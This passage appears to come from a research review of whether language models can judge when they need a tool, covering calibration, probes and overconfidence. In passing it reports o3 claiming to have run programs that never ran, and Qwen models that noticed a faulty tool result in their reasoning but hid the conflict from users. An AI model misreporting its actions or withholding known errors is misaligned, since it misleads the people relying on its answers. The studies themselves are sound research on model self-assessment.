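| GPT-5.5 | 72 | 29 | 99 | 66 | 81 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66 | 31 | 90 | 61 | 11 | 97 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62 | 63 | 42 | 97 | 1 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 60 | 56 | 78 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59 | 94 | 42 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 52 | 5 | 31 | 11 | 0 | 56 |
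| Llama 3.2 3B | 18 | 97 | 17 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

GPT-5.5's 81% on squares is doubtful, because Wu, Lee and colleagues also report that its best policy would have been to call the calculator on every square. That would be true only if the model got no squares right without the calculator.

Four of the models called the calculator on nearly every product and square. This was sensible for the squares, but Qwen3-30B Instruct didn't need it for 78% of the products. Llama called it on all 1,000 squares and still got none right. On the word problems, telling Llama to use the calculator turned 219 of its right answers into wrong ones and corrected only 10. The same instruction lowered the scores of five other models, and only GPT-5.5 improved. A calculator can't help a model turn a story into the right expression, and calling it adds steps that can go wrong.

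Mistral had the opposite problem. It got no squares right without the calculator, which would have corrected 656 of them, but it failed to call the calculator for 305 of those. It also made 204 calls on the other 344 squares, where the calculator did not help. It was therefore no more likely to call the calculator on squares where a call was useful (54%) than on those where it wasn't (59%). Its low call rate did suit the word problems, where forcing it to use the calculator cut its score from 52% to 28%.

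GPT-5.5 rarely reported needing help, but sometimes called the calculator anyway. On the multiplication problems, its reports were more accurate than its decisions to use the calculator, since it got 99% right alone but called the calculator on 66%. It also rarely reported needing help on the word problems, although it got 28% of them wrong alone.

A model's perceived need for help depends on how researchers ask about it. When Wu, Lee and colleagues tested models on factual questions, asking "Do you need help?" could produce noticeably different results from asking "Do you know the answer?" Answers that change with the wording are weak evidence that a model has a settled belief about whether it needs help.

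### Easy tasks and unnecessary calls

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark called When2Tool to study these decisions. It has 18 environments, each with its own tools and tasks at three levels of difficulty. Fifteen of them pose single-step tasks, and three require a chain of three steps. Some test calculation, some test knowledge, and others test whether a model can follow a procedure:

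| Level | Calculation | Knowledge | Procedure | Average accuracy without tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 + 20 | The capital of France | The output of one line of code | 69.4 |
| Medium | (810 × 87) − 85 + 178 | The chemical symbol for tin | The output of a short loop | 54.4 |
| Hard | The product of an 11-digit and a 12-digit number | A fact about an invented organisation | The output of a loop that runs 111 times | 15.5 |

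Sun and colleagues set the levels by the size of the numbers, the obscurity of the facts and the length of the procedures. They then checked the levels by having six Qwen and Llama models answer without tools. The last column shows the resulting accuracies.

Given tools but no advice on when to use them, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks and Qwen3-1.7B made 864. The Llama figure is better evidence of overuse, because Llama got about 75% of the easy tasks right without tools. Qwen got only 37% right, so it needed many of its calls.

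Telling the models to use tools only if necessary barely reduced their tool calls, by 0.06 per task on average. When told that tools were expensive, the models made 0.46 fewer calls per task, but they dropped some calls they needed, and accuracy fell by 8.4 percentage points overall and by 11.1 points on the hard tasks.

Sun and colleagues also instructed the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. This worked moderately well for Qwen3-14B, which made 28% fewer calls while its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.0%. But the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 83.1% to 47.9%. Both Llama models wrote that they would call a tool and then produced almost no valid calls, unlike o3, which claimed to have already run programs that never ran. The Llama models may still have judged correctly whether they needed a tool, since the failure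 came after that judgement.

### Predicting need from internal states

Sun and colleagues next tested whether the models' internal states indicated the need for a tool more accurately than their behaviour did. They ran each model without tools on 900 training tasks and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model got it wrong. They recorded the model's internal values at the last token of each prompt, before it had written anything, and trained a linear probe on these values to estimate the probability that the model needed a tool.

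The probes had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96 on 2,250 new tasks, and also worked for the Llama models that failed to make tool calls after reasoning. Sun and colleagues conclude that models already represent internally when they need tools but do not use that information.

They used the probe in a method called Probe&Prefill. If the estimated probability that the model needs a tool is below a chosen threshold, a program starts the model's answer with a sentence saying that it can solve the task directly. Otherwise, the first sentence says that it needs a tool. The model writes the rest and can still do the opposite of what that sentence says. Reading the probe takes less than a millisecond, and raising the threshold reduces the number of tool calls.

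With a threshold of 0.5, the method cut calls by an average of 38% and accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points, but results varied widely between models. Qwen3-4B also made 38% fewer calls and lost only 0.7 points, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.8 points. Llama 3.3 70B gained 5.2 points, but its accuracy was nearly the same at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so the gain probably came from having an opening sentence at all, or from something else in the setup, rather than from the probe's predictions.

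### Self-knowledge or visible difficulty

A model can contain useful information about its chances of success and still use it poorly. This may explain why Sun and colleagues claim that models already know when they need tools, while Wu, Lee and colleagues call them unreliable judges of need. Sun and colleagues measured what a trained classifier can extract from models, whereas Wu, Lee and colleagues looked mainly at the models' statements and behavior.

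The comparison also favors the probe, which was trained on 900 of the model's successes and failures. The model judged its chances without seeing any such record.

Sun and colleagues compared the probe with a simpler method on Qwen3-4B. They asked the model whether it could solve the task without tools and used the probability of "No" as the score. At about 0.76 tool calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe and 87.1% with the simpler method. The model's own answer was therefore a fairly good guide to when it needed a tool, though not as good as the probe.

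The probe may also be detecting visible signs of difficulty. Adding 20 and 20 looks different from multiplying two numbers in the billions, so anyone could guess which needs a calculator. In multiplication, the length of the numbers alone can give an AUROC near 1, and a high score on a mixture of easy and hard tasks likewise doesn't require self-knowledge.

Sun and colleagues' probes did well within each level too, with AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.91 on the medium tasks. But each level mixes 15 kinds of task. The medium tasks include the symbol for tin, which most models know, and cryptographic hashes of short phrases, which a model can hardly compute without a program. A probe could tell many of these tasks apart by recognising what kind they are.

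Sun and colleagues trained a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, without using the model's results. At one setting, it led to 82.2% accuracy with 0.469 calculator calls per task, compared with 84.8% and 0.456 for the original probe. Training on the model's results therefore helped, but the probe trained only on difficulty did nearly as well. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the probe to be independent of surface cues.

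Wu, Lee and colleagues have better evidence that a model's internal states contain more information than how difficult a question looks. To predict when each open model needed a web search, they trained a classifier on its internal states and a separate language model that read only the question. gpt-oss-120b reached a factual accuracy of 78% with 351 searches when using the classifier, and 71% with 348 when using the separate model. The classifier also led to better answers for the other five models, though the number of searches varied more. The questions were about people, places and other named things, so the advantage may not carry over to arithmetic. The separate model may also have needed more training examples than the few hundred it received.

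The strength of the signal depends on the test. On web-search questions, the classifiers of Wu, Lee and colleagues had AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.88. Sun and colleagues' probe for Qwen3-4B scored 0.95 on their benchmark, but only 0.67 to 0.80 on six sets of ordinary questions it was not trained on.

A stricter test would use multiplication problems of a single length and adapt an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who had models predict each other's behaviour. Researchers could train two probes to predict one model's mistakes, the first using that model's internal states and the second using a different model's. If both probes did equally well, the signal would reflect the problems rather than the model making the mistakes.

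### How rewards shape the number of calls

Zeng and colleagues studied whether models call tools more often when they need them more. They gave 16 models a Python interpreter and sorted school mathematics problems by whether each model solved them in at least four of eight attempts without tools. Models made an average of 0.93 calls per problem on those they could usually solve, and the three groups of models tested made only 0.05 to 0.15 more calls per problem on the rest.

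When the models had the interpreter, their accuracy on the easier problems fell by 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on the group. Some of this drop probably comes from how the problems were sorted, because a model that solved a problem by luck in its first eight attempts would tend to do worse in the next eight, with or without tools.

For a finer measure, Zeng and colleagues had models attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools. When given tools, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it got right more than 90% of the time without them, but often made none on problems it almost never got right. They call this an "epistemic illusion", in which models misjudge what they know. But they inferred this from the tool calls without asking the models what they believed, and a model that calls tools out of habit would behave in much the same way.

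Their training experiments show how such a habit could arise. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, its calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. Their rule for worthwhile calls predicts this increase, because even a tiny improvement in accuracy justifies another call when calls carry no penalty.

Zeng and colleagues then continued the training with a small penalty for each tool call in a correct answer. Across three sets of problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem, while its accuracy fell by about one percentage point. A larger model cut its calls from 2.8 to 1.1 with no loss of accuracy. The smaller model's calls fell by 86% on school problems and by 49% to 71% on competition problems, so it may have learned something about when it didn't need the tool, but much of the change was a general drop in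 calls.

In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained models to prefer correct solutions with few tool calls over solutions with many. One model's calls fell by 83%. They describe this as aligning the model's view of its knowledge with what it actually knows, but the training directly favoured fewer calls, so the drop doesn't show whether that view changed or only the model's habits did.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples of good decisions, in which the solution answered directly where the model could and used a tool where it couldn't. This didn't reduce the model's tool calls, which rose slightly from 0.94 to 1.00 per task. The studies of penalties and examples used different models and tasks, so they don't show that penalties always work better.

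### Trusting a faulty calculator

A model also has to decide whether to accept a tool's result. In September 2026, Yang, Song and colleagues, in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models 300 calculations and a program for running code, then secretly altered the program's output. They multiplied or divided each result by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. For example, multiplying the result of 4,738 × 6,291 by 1.07 would give the model 31,893,231 instead of 29,806,758, an error it could catch by rounding the two numbers and multiplying them.

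The models gave the altered result as their answer 35.5% of the time overall, and 33.5% of the time on problems they could solve without the tool. Four OpenAI models solved 85% to 94% of the problems without the tool, but gave the altered result on 49% to 60% of the ones they could solve. Gemini 3.7 Flash did this on only 7.1% of the problems it could solve.

Believing a calculator over one's own arithmetic is usually reasonable. People who get a different answer from a calculator tend to assume that they made the mistake, and text about computers gives a model good reason to assume the same. It is therefore easier to see why a model would accept a result that is off by a few percent than one with the wrong sign, and the models did accept altered results more often when the sign was right.

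Whether models accepted an altered result depended far more on its source than on its size. Six models adopted altered results 40.2% of the time when a tool returned them, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same numbers. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool and how the conversation proceeded, so trust in tools may not explain the whole gap. Still, the models could evidently reject many of these numbers.

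Some models noticed a problem with the tool's result but didn't tell the user. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a wrong result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of runs and the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across the code and web-search tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained altered information included a warning. Telling models to check conflicting results with further calls reduced how often they adopted wrong code results from 40.2% to 30.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tool worked properly.

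Yang and colleagues also trained linear probes on three models' internal states, recorded after the tool had returned a result. The probes separated correct from altered results almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.99. But half of the altered results had the wrong sign, so many were easy to spot without redoing the calculation.

### Beliefs or habits

None of these four studies had models predict their success on the same problems with and without a tool, so they can't show directly whether access to a tool changes a model's estimate of its own abilities.

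The indirect evidence suggests that models call tools mostly out of habit, not because they judge that they need help. GPT-5.5 called the calculator while reporting that it needed no help, and Zeng and colleagues changed how often models used tools by adding a small penalty for each call. Models were also much more likely to accept a number from a tool than the same number from a user, even on calculations they could do themselves. On factual questions, though, gpt-oss-120b mostly called the search tool when it had reported needing help, so tool use is related to stated beliefs in at least one model.

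Researchers could test this by asking a model for both forecasts before and after training it with a penalty for calculator calls. If its calls fell by two-thirds while its forecast for working alone stayed the same, the training would have changed its calculator use but not its judgement of its own ability. If the forecast rose towards the model's actual accuracy, the training would also have improved that judgement.

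## Whether reasoning training corrects the self-assessment

Reasoning training rewards a model for reaching right answers after writing a long chain of thought. The model may then succeed more often, use a safer method out of habit, or get better at predicting which tasks it will fail. Only better prediction improves its self-assessment, but a higher success rate can be mistaken for it.

In an invented example, a model estimates its chance of success before each of 100 multiplications. The table compares it with two possible results of further training:

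| Version | Stated chance of success | Right answers | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% on all 100 | 50 | 40 points | 0.5 |
| More accurate | 90% on all 100 | 85 | 5 points | 0.5 |
| Better at predicting | 90% on 50, 10% on 50 | 45 + 5 = 50 | 0 points | 0.9 |

The more accurate version has lost most of its overconfidence because it gets more problems right, while its estimates have stayed the same. The version that better predicts which problems it will get right still gets half of them wrong, but sending a calculator the 50 problems to which it gives a 10% chance of success would correct 45 of its 50 mistakes.

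Claude Haiku 4.5 spelled out every word in Halimeh and colleagues' letter-counting test. Its success doesn't show that it could tell hard words from easy ones, because always spelling words out is a safe habit that requires no prediction about which ones it would get wrong. A model would show evidence of judgement if it spelled words out more often when its immediate answer would be wrong.

### The D's in "DEEPSEEK"

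In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK", and told it to give just the number if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In ten separate attempts, it answered 2 or 3. They got similarly poor results from Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with answers as high as 7. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on the same base as V3, spelled out the name, went through the letters and correctly answered 1.

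The researchers quote R1 as spelling "DeepSeek" D-E-E-P-S-E-K, with one E missing. This didn't affect its count of the D's, but a count of the E's from the same spelling would have been wrong.

Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's mistake to a poor model, meaning one badly suited to the task, rather than to a missing arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday. They mention tokens as one obstacle that reasoning overcomes, and give the split of "DEEPSEEK" as D/EEP/SEE/K. The only D has its own token, so a correct count only required identifying that the other three tokens contain none. Tokenization therefore explains this mistake less well than it explains mistakes on "strawberry".

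"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models guess when they are unsure because most tests reward it. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The paper proposes that tests state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a target of 90%, the penalty is nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

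The argument compares guessing with giving up, but a model asked to count letters has the further option of working out the answer. Suppose it would be right 40% of the time by guessing and 98% of the time by spelling the word first. These are its expected scores:

| Choice | No penalty for mistakes | Nine points off for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.40 | −5.00 |
| Spell the word, then count | 0.98 | 0.80 |
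| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Spelling out the word scores highest under both rules. Right-or-wrong grading therefore explains why a model guesses instead of saying "I don't know", but not why it guesses when it could have spelled out the word. If anything, this grading should teach a model to spell, provided the model can write out its steps and finds the method during training. R1's behaviour fits this, since its developers trained it largely by rewarding right answers.

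Because V3 was instructed to give only a number, it couldn't write out the letters and had to either guess or admit ignorance. Its answers varied between attempts, so it was probably unsure. A model certain of a wrong count would have answered under either scoring rule, because a penalty for mistakes discourages only guesses the model considers risky.

### What rewards for right answers do to confidence

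Rewarding a model only for right answers does not train it to state its confidence accurately. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They compared rewarding only right answers with also rewarding accurate confidence.

Their main measure, calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. These are results on 1,000 other problems:

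| Model and training | Right answers (%) | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 76.1 | 20.8 | 0.644 |
| 7B, right answers only | 78.9 | 21.1 | 0.502 |
| 7B, also confidence before thinking | 80.1 | 7.0 | 0.681 |
| 7B, also confidence before and after | 78.0 | 2.8 | 0.806 |
| 30B, before | 75.1 | 13.7 | 0.609 |
| 30B, right answers only | 83.3 | 16.2 | 0.528 |
| 30B, also confidence before thinking | 82.8 | 2.3 | 0.508 |
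| 30B, also confidence before and after | 81.7 | 2.2 | 0.797 |

Rewarding only right answers made both models more accurate, but it reduced their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones almost to chance and did not reduce their calibration error. For the 7B model, accuracy and calibration error add up to 100%, as they would if the model claimed to be certain nearly every time. The 30B model's figures add up to 99.5%. Stated confidence seems to have risen along with accuracy here, whereas in the invented example it stayed the same, so overconfidence fell.

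The 30B model trained with a reward for confidence stated before thinking has a calibration error of only 2.3 points and an AUROC of 0.508. A model that answered "83%" to every question would score almost the same on both measures.

The scores in the rows for confidence before and after refer to the estimate the model gave after answering. Training can teach a model to judge its own finished answers, though accuracy fell by one or two points. The scores don't measure whether the model can forecast its success equally well before answering.

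Finlay and colleagues also found that forecasts are harder to train. Their method has a model attempt the same problem several times and reinforces the attempts that earn more reward than the others. If six of eight attempts succeed, the right forecast is 75% for all eight. When the model gives nearly the same forecast each time, all eight earn nearly the same reward, so the training has nothing to reinforce. In early runs, the forecasts collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. The researchers had to train the forecasts separately first, which took 400 of the 500 training steps for the 7B model.

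*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that accuracy can rise without self-assessment improving. The researchers taught seven open models new facts. All seven then answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at judging whether they could when asked "Can you answer this question correctly?" Qwen2.5-3B improved from 39% to 51% correct while its AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519. Training the model's judgement afterwards raised the AUROC to 0.790 and kept nearly all of the new knowledge. Learning facts differs from learning to reason, but in both studies self-assessment improved only when the researchers trained it directly.

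### Forecasts before coding tasks

The most thorough test of how well models predict their own success before attempting a task comes from programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to succeed at each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them do the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models but showed no trend among the Llama and GPT models.

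Most models were somewhat better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. The Claude models seemed to be improving at this, though most still had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models.

Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero for models that can reason. Otherwise, a model could write and check a short program in its hidden chain of thought before stating its probability of success, and would then be reporting on an attempt it had already made rather than forecasting one. Turning reasoning off prevents this, but it also means the forecasts can't show whether reasoning helps.

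In a second experiment, models were offered nine coding jobs in sequence, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. The jobs were chosen so that a model could do about half of them, and it was told the result of each job it accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the jobs by the fifth offer and began to make a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Sonnet's AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious without getting better at recognising the jobs it would fail. Declining more jobs made it profitable because it already had some ability to rank them by how likely it was to succeed, but had been accepting too many to benefit from that ability.

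The last experiment used 499 repairs to real software. Reasoning could stay on because each repair takes many steps, so a model could not finish one while making its first estimate. After each step, ten models and settings estimated their chance of eventual success. Barkan and colleagues expected the reasoning models to do better, but found them about equal to the others or worse, both in overconfidence and in telling successes from failures. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 told the two apart significantly better after submitting its work than at the first step, but it did not at medium reasoning effort. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked.

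Overconfidence probably carries over from coding to spelling and arithmetic, since it appeared in every model family, but its size may differ. The length of the numbers is a good guide to how hard a multiplication is, while coding tasks have no such simple indicator. A forecast for multiplication must also account for whether the model will be able to write out the steps, which matters less for tasks with long answers.

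### When a forecast becomes an attempt

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, ran into the same measurement problem with mathematics. They asked 20 models whether they could solve various problems, without asking for the solutions. For each pair of models, they checked whether the one that said yes did better than the one that said no.

On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which items were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said they could answer. Once Moran and Whiting adjusted for differences in overall accuracy, a model's confidence predicted another model's results about as well as its own. Mathematics looked like an exception only when a reasoning model was paired with a non-reasoning one. The reasoning models had started to solve the problems in their chains of thought when asked only whether they could solve them.

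An answer obtained this way can still be useful. It is sensible for a model to request a calculator after struggling with a multiplication, although the attempt uses computation. But the result would not show that the model could have identified the problem as too hard at the start, so it would be of little help to a user who wants to know before committing to a long attempt.

Researchers could limit this by giving the model too few tokens during the forecast to work out the answer. With 50 tokens, a model could hardly multiply two fifteen-digit numbers, but it could still consider their length and what it knows of its past results. The same model would forecast and then attempt the multiplication twice, once with reasoning off and once with it on.

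The closest published comparisons mostly concern tasks other than spelling, counting and arithmetic. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) has the strongest evidence in favour of reasoning models. It reports that stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual chance of being right for five reasoning models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and only 0.48 for the other models. However, correlation doesn't measure constant overestimation, since a model whose stated confidence is always 20 points too high can still have a correlation of 1. The study also compares different models, so the gap may have causes other than reasoning training, and the reasoning models may have worked on the questions before stating their confidence.

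Attempting a problem tends to give a model useful information about whether its answer is correct. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence stated after answering was generally a better guide to correctness than confidence stated before, with the largest gains in mathematics, though most improvements were modest. But in *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was substantially worse calibrated after solving logic problems than before.

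Reasoning can also make a model more definite about whether it can solve a problem without making that judgement more accurate. Fu and colleagues stopped Qwen2.5-7B at various points in its solutions to mathematics problems and asked whether it could solve them. Its answers came closer to a definite yes or no as it got further into a solution. But the researchers compared these answers with the model's final yes or no, not with whether its solution was correct, so this part of their study can't show that its judgement improved.

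### More doubt in the text

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones from seven families. Reasoning training had made expressions of doubt, such as "wait, let me check that" in a chain of thought, more common but apparently no better matched to the need for doubt. The reasoning models acknowledged uncertainty in 25% to 85% of their responses, compared with 4% to 28% for the others, and corrected themselves far more often. But on one set of mathematics problems, well-calibrated confidence appeared in 66.1% of the reasoning models' responses and 67.9% of the others'.

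Reasoning models show limited self-knowledge when deciding whether to use a tool. *Nudgeability* (2026) let them pass problems to one. In 17 of 18 experiments with open models, they did so more often on problems they would have failed alone, but the median difference was only 5.6 percentage points. Inserting a sentence expressing confidence or doubt into their reasoning also changed how often they used the tool, largely regardless of whether they needed it.

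A model could also respond to low confidence by reasoning longer. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), nine models rated their chances on 100 problems before attempting them, and most were right more often on the problems they rated higher. But low ratings did not consistently lead to longer reasoning. The Anthropic models wrote less on problems they rated higher, while several open models wrote more on them.

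### Counting with and without thinking

*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, September 2026) is closer to the tasks this report covers, since it compares the same models with and without reasoning on counting letters. Seven models were shown one letter at a time and then asked which of two letters had appeared more often. The standard version used 40 letters, for instance 22 A's and 18 B's. Each model answered from the same conversation, once immediately and once after thinking.

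When the models answered without thinking, they relied too much on the last few letters. They were scored on the probability they assigned to the right answer, with heavy penalties for confident mistakes, and in most conditions a model assigning 50% to each letter would have scored better. With thinking, they gave nearly equal weight to letters throughout the sequence and did much better. In examples of their reasoning, they went back over the letters and wrote down running totals.

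The amount of thinking rose mainly with the number of letters, and much less with how close the two totals were. A model that recounts the whole sequence every time has a reliable method and doesn't have to judge whether its immediate answer would have been good enough.

Xue and colleagues also tested whether feedback could replace the thinking. The models played ten games of 20 letters in one conversation, answering immediately and learning each time whether they were right. Over the ten games their answers got worse on average, while they became more confident, in the sense that their probabilities became more concentrated on a single choice. The researchers did not ask the models to forecast their results.

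Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) also tested models with and without reasoning in *AwarenessBench*, a set of tests of self-knowledge and related abilities. In its knowledge-boundary test, a model answers a difficult science or general question and then says whether it knows how to solve it. The score is the share of questions on which this judgement matches whether the answer was correct. The model judges itself only after answering, and if it always says yes, its score equals its accuracy. If reasoning raised such a model from 50% to 80% correct, its self-knowledge score would rise by 30 points even though its self-assessment had not changed. The test therefore does little to show whether reasoning improves a model's predictions about itself or only its answers.

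### Rare mistakes on easy questions

As models improve, their mistakes become rarer and harder to foresee. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. These models could solve every group at least some of the time, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability.

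To target weak spots, Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and 12 of the test's 544 questions are basic arithmetic. Extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with images, so the remaining errors are better evidence of how models read images than of how they spell or do arithmetic.

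Rare errors compound in the same way on any task, however. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try gets four tries in a row right only 88.5% of the time.

If a model answers 97% of questions correctly, a forecast of 97% for every question would be right on average, but to give useful warnings the model would have to distinguish coming failures from coming successes very well. Suppose it will get 30 of 1,000 questions wrong, and it flags 80% of the failures and only 10% of the successes, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.85. It then flags 24 failures and 97 successes, so about four in five warnings are false alarms. The model would also have few mistakes to learn from, and if they had little in common, past failures would hardly help it recognise the next one.

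Some errors can't be predicted individually, even with a complete record of past results. In Halimeh and colleagues' letter-counting test, GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning on got "waspbewwy" wrong in 19 of 100 attempts. A good forecast would therefore give it an 81% chance of getting that word right, well below the forecast for "raspberry". But the question was identical each time, so no one could predict from the question alone which attempts would fail. The larger GPT-5.4 was easier to predict on this word because it always failed with reasoning off and always succeeded with it on.
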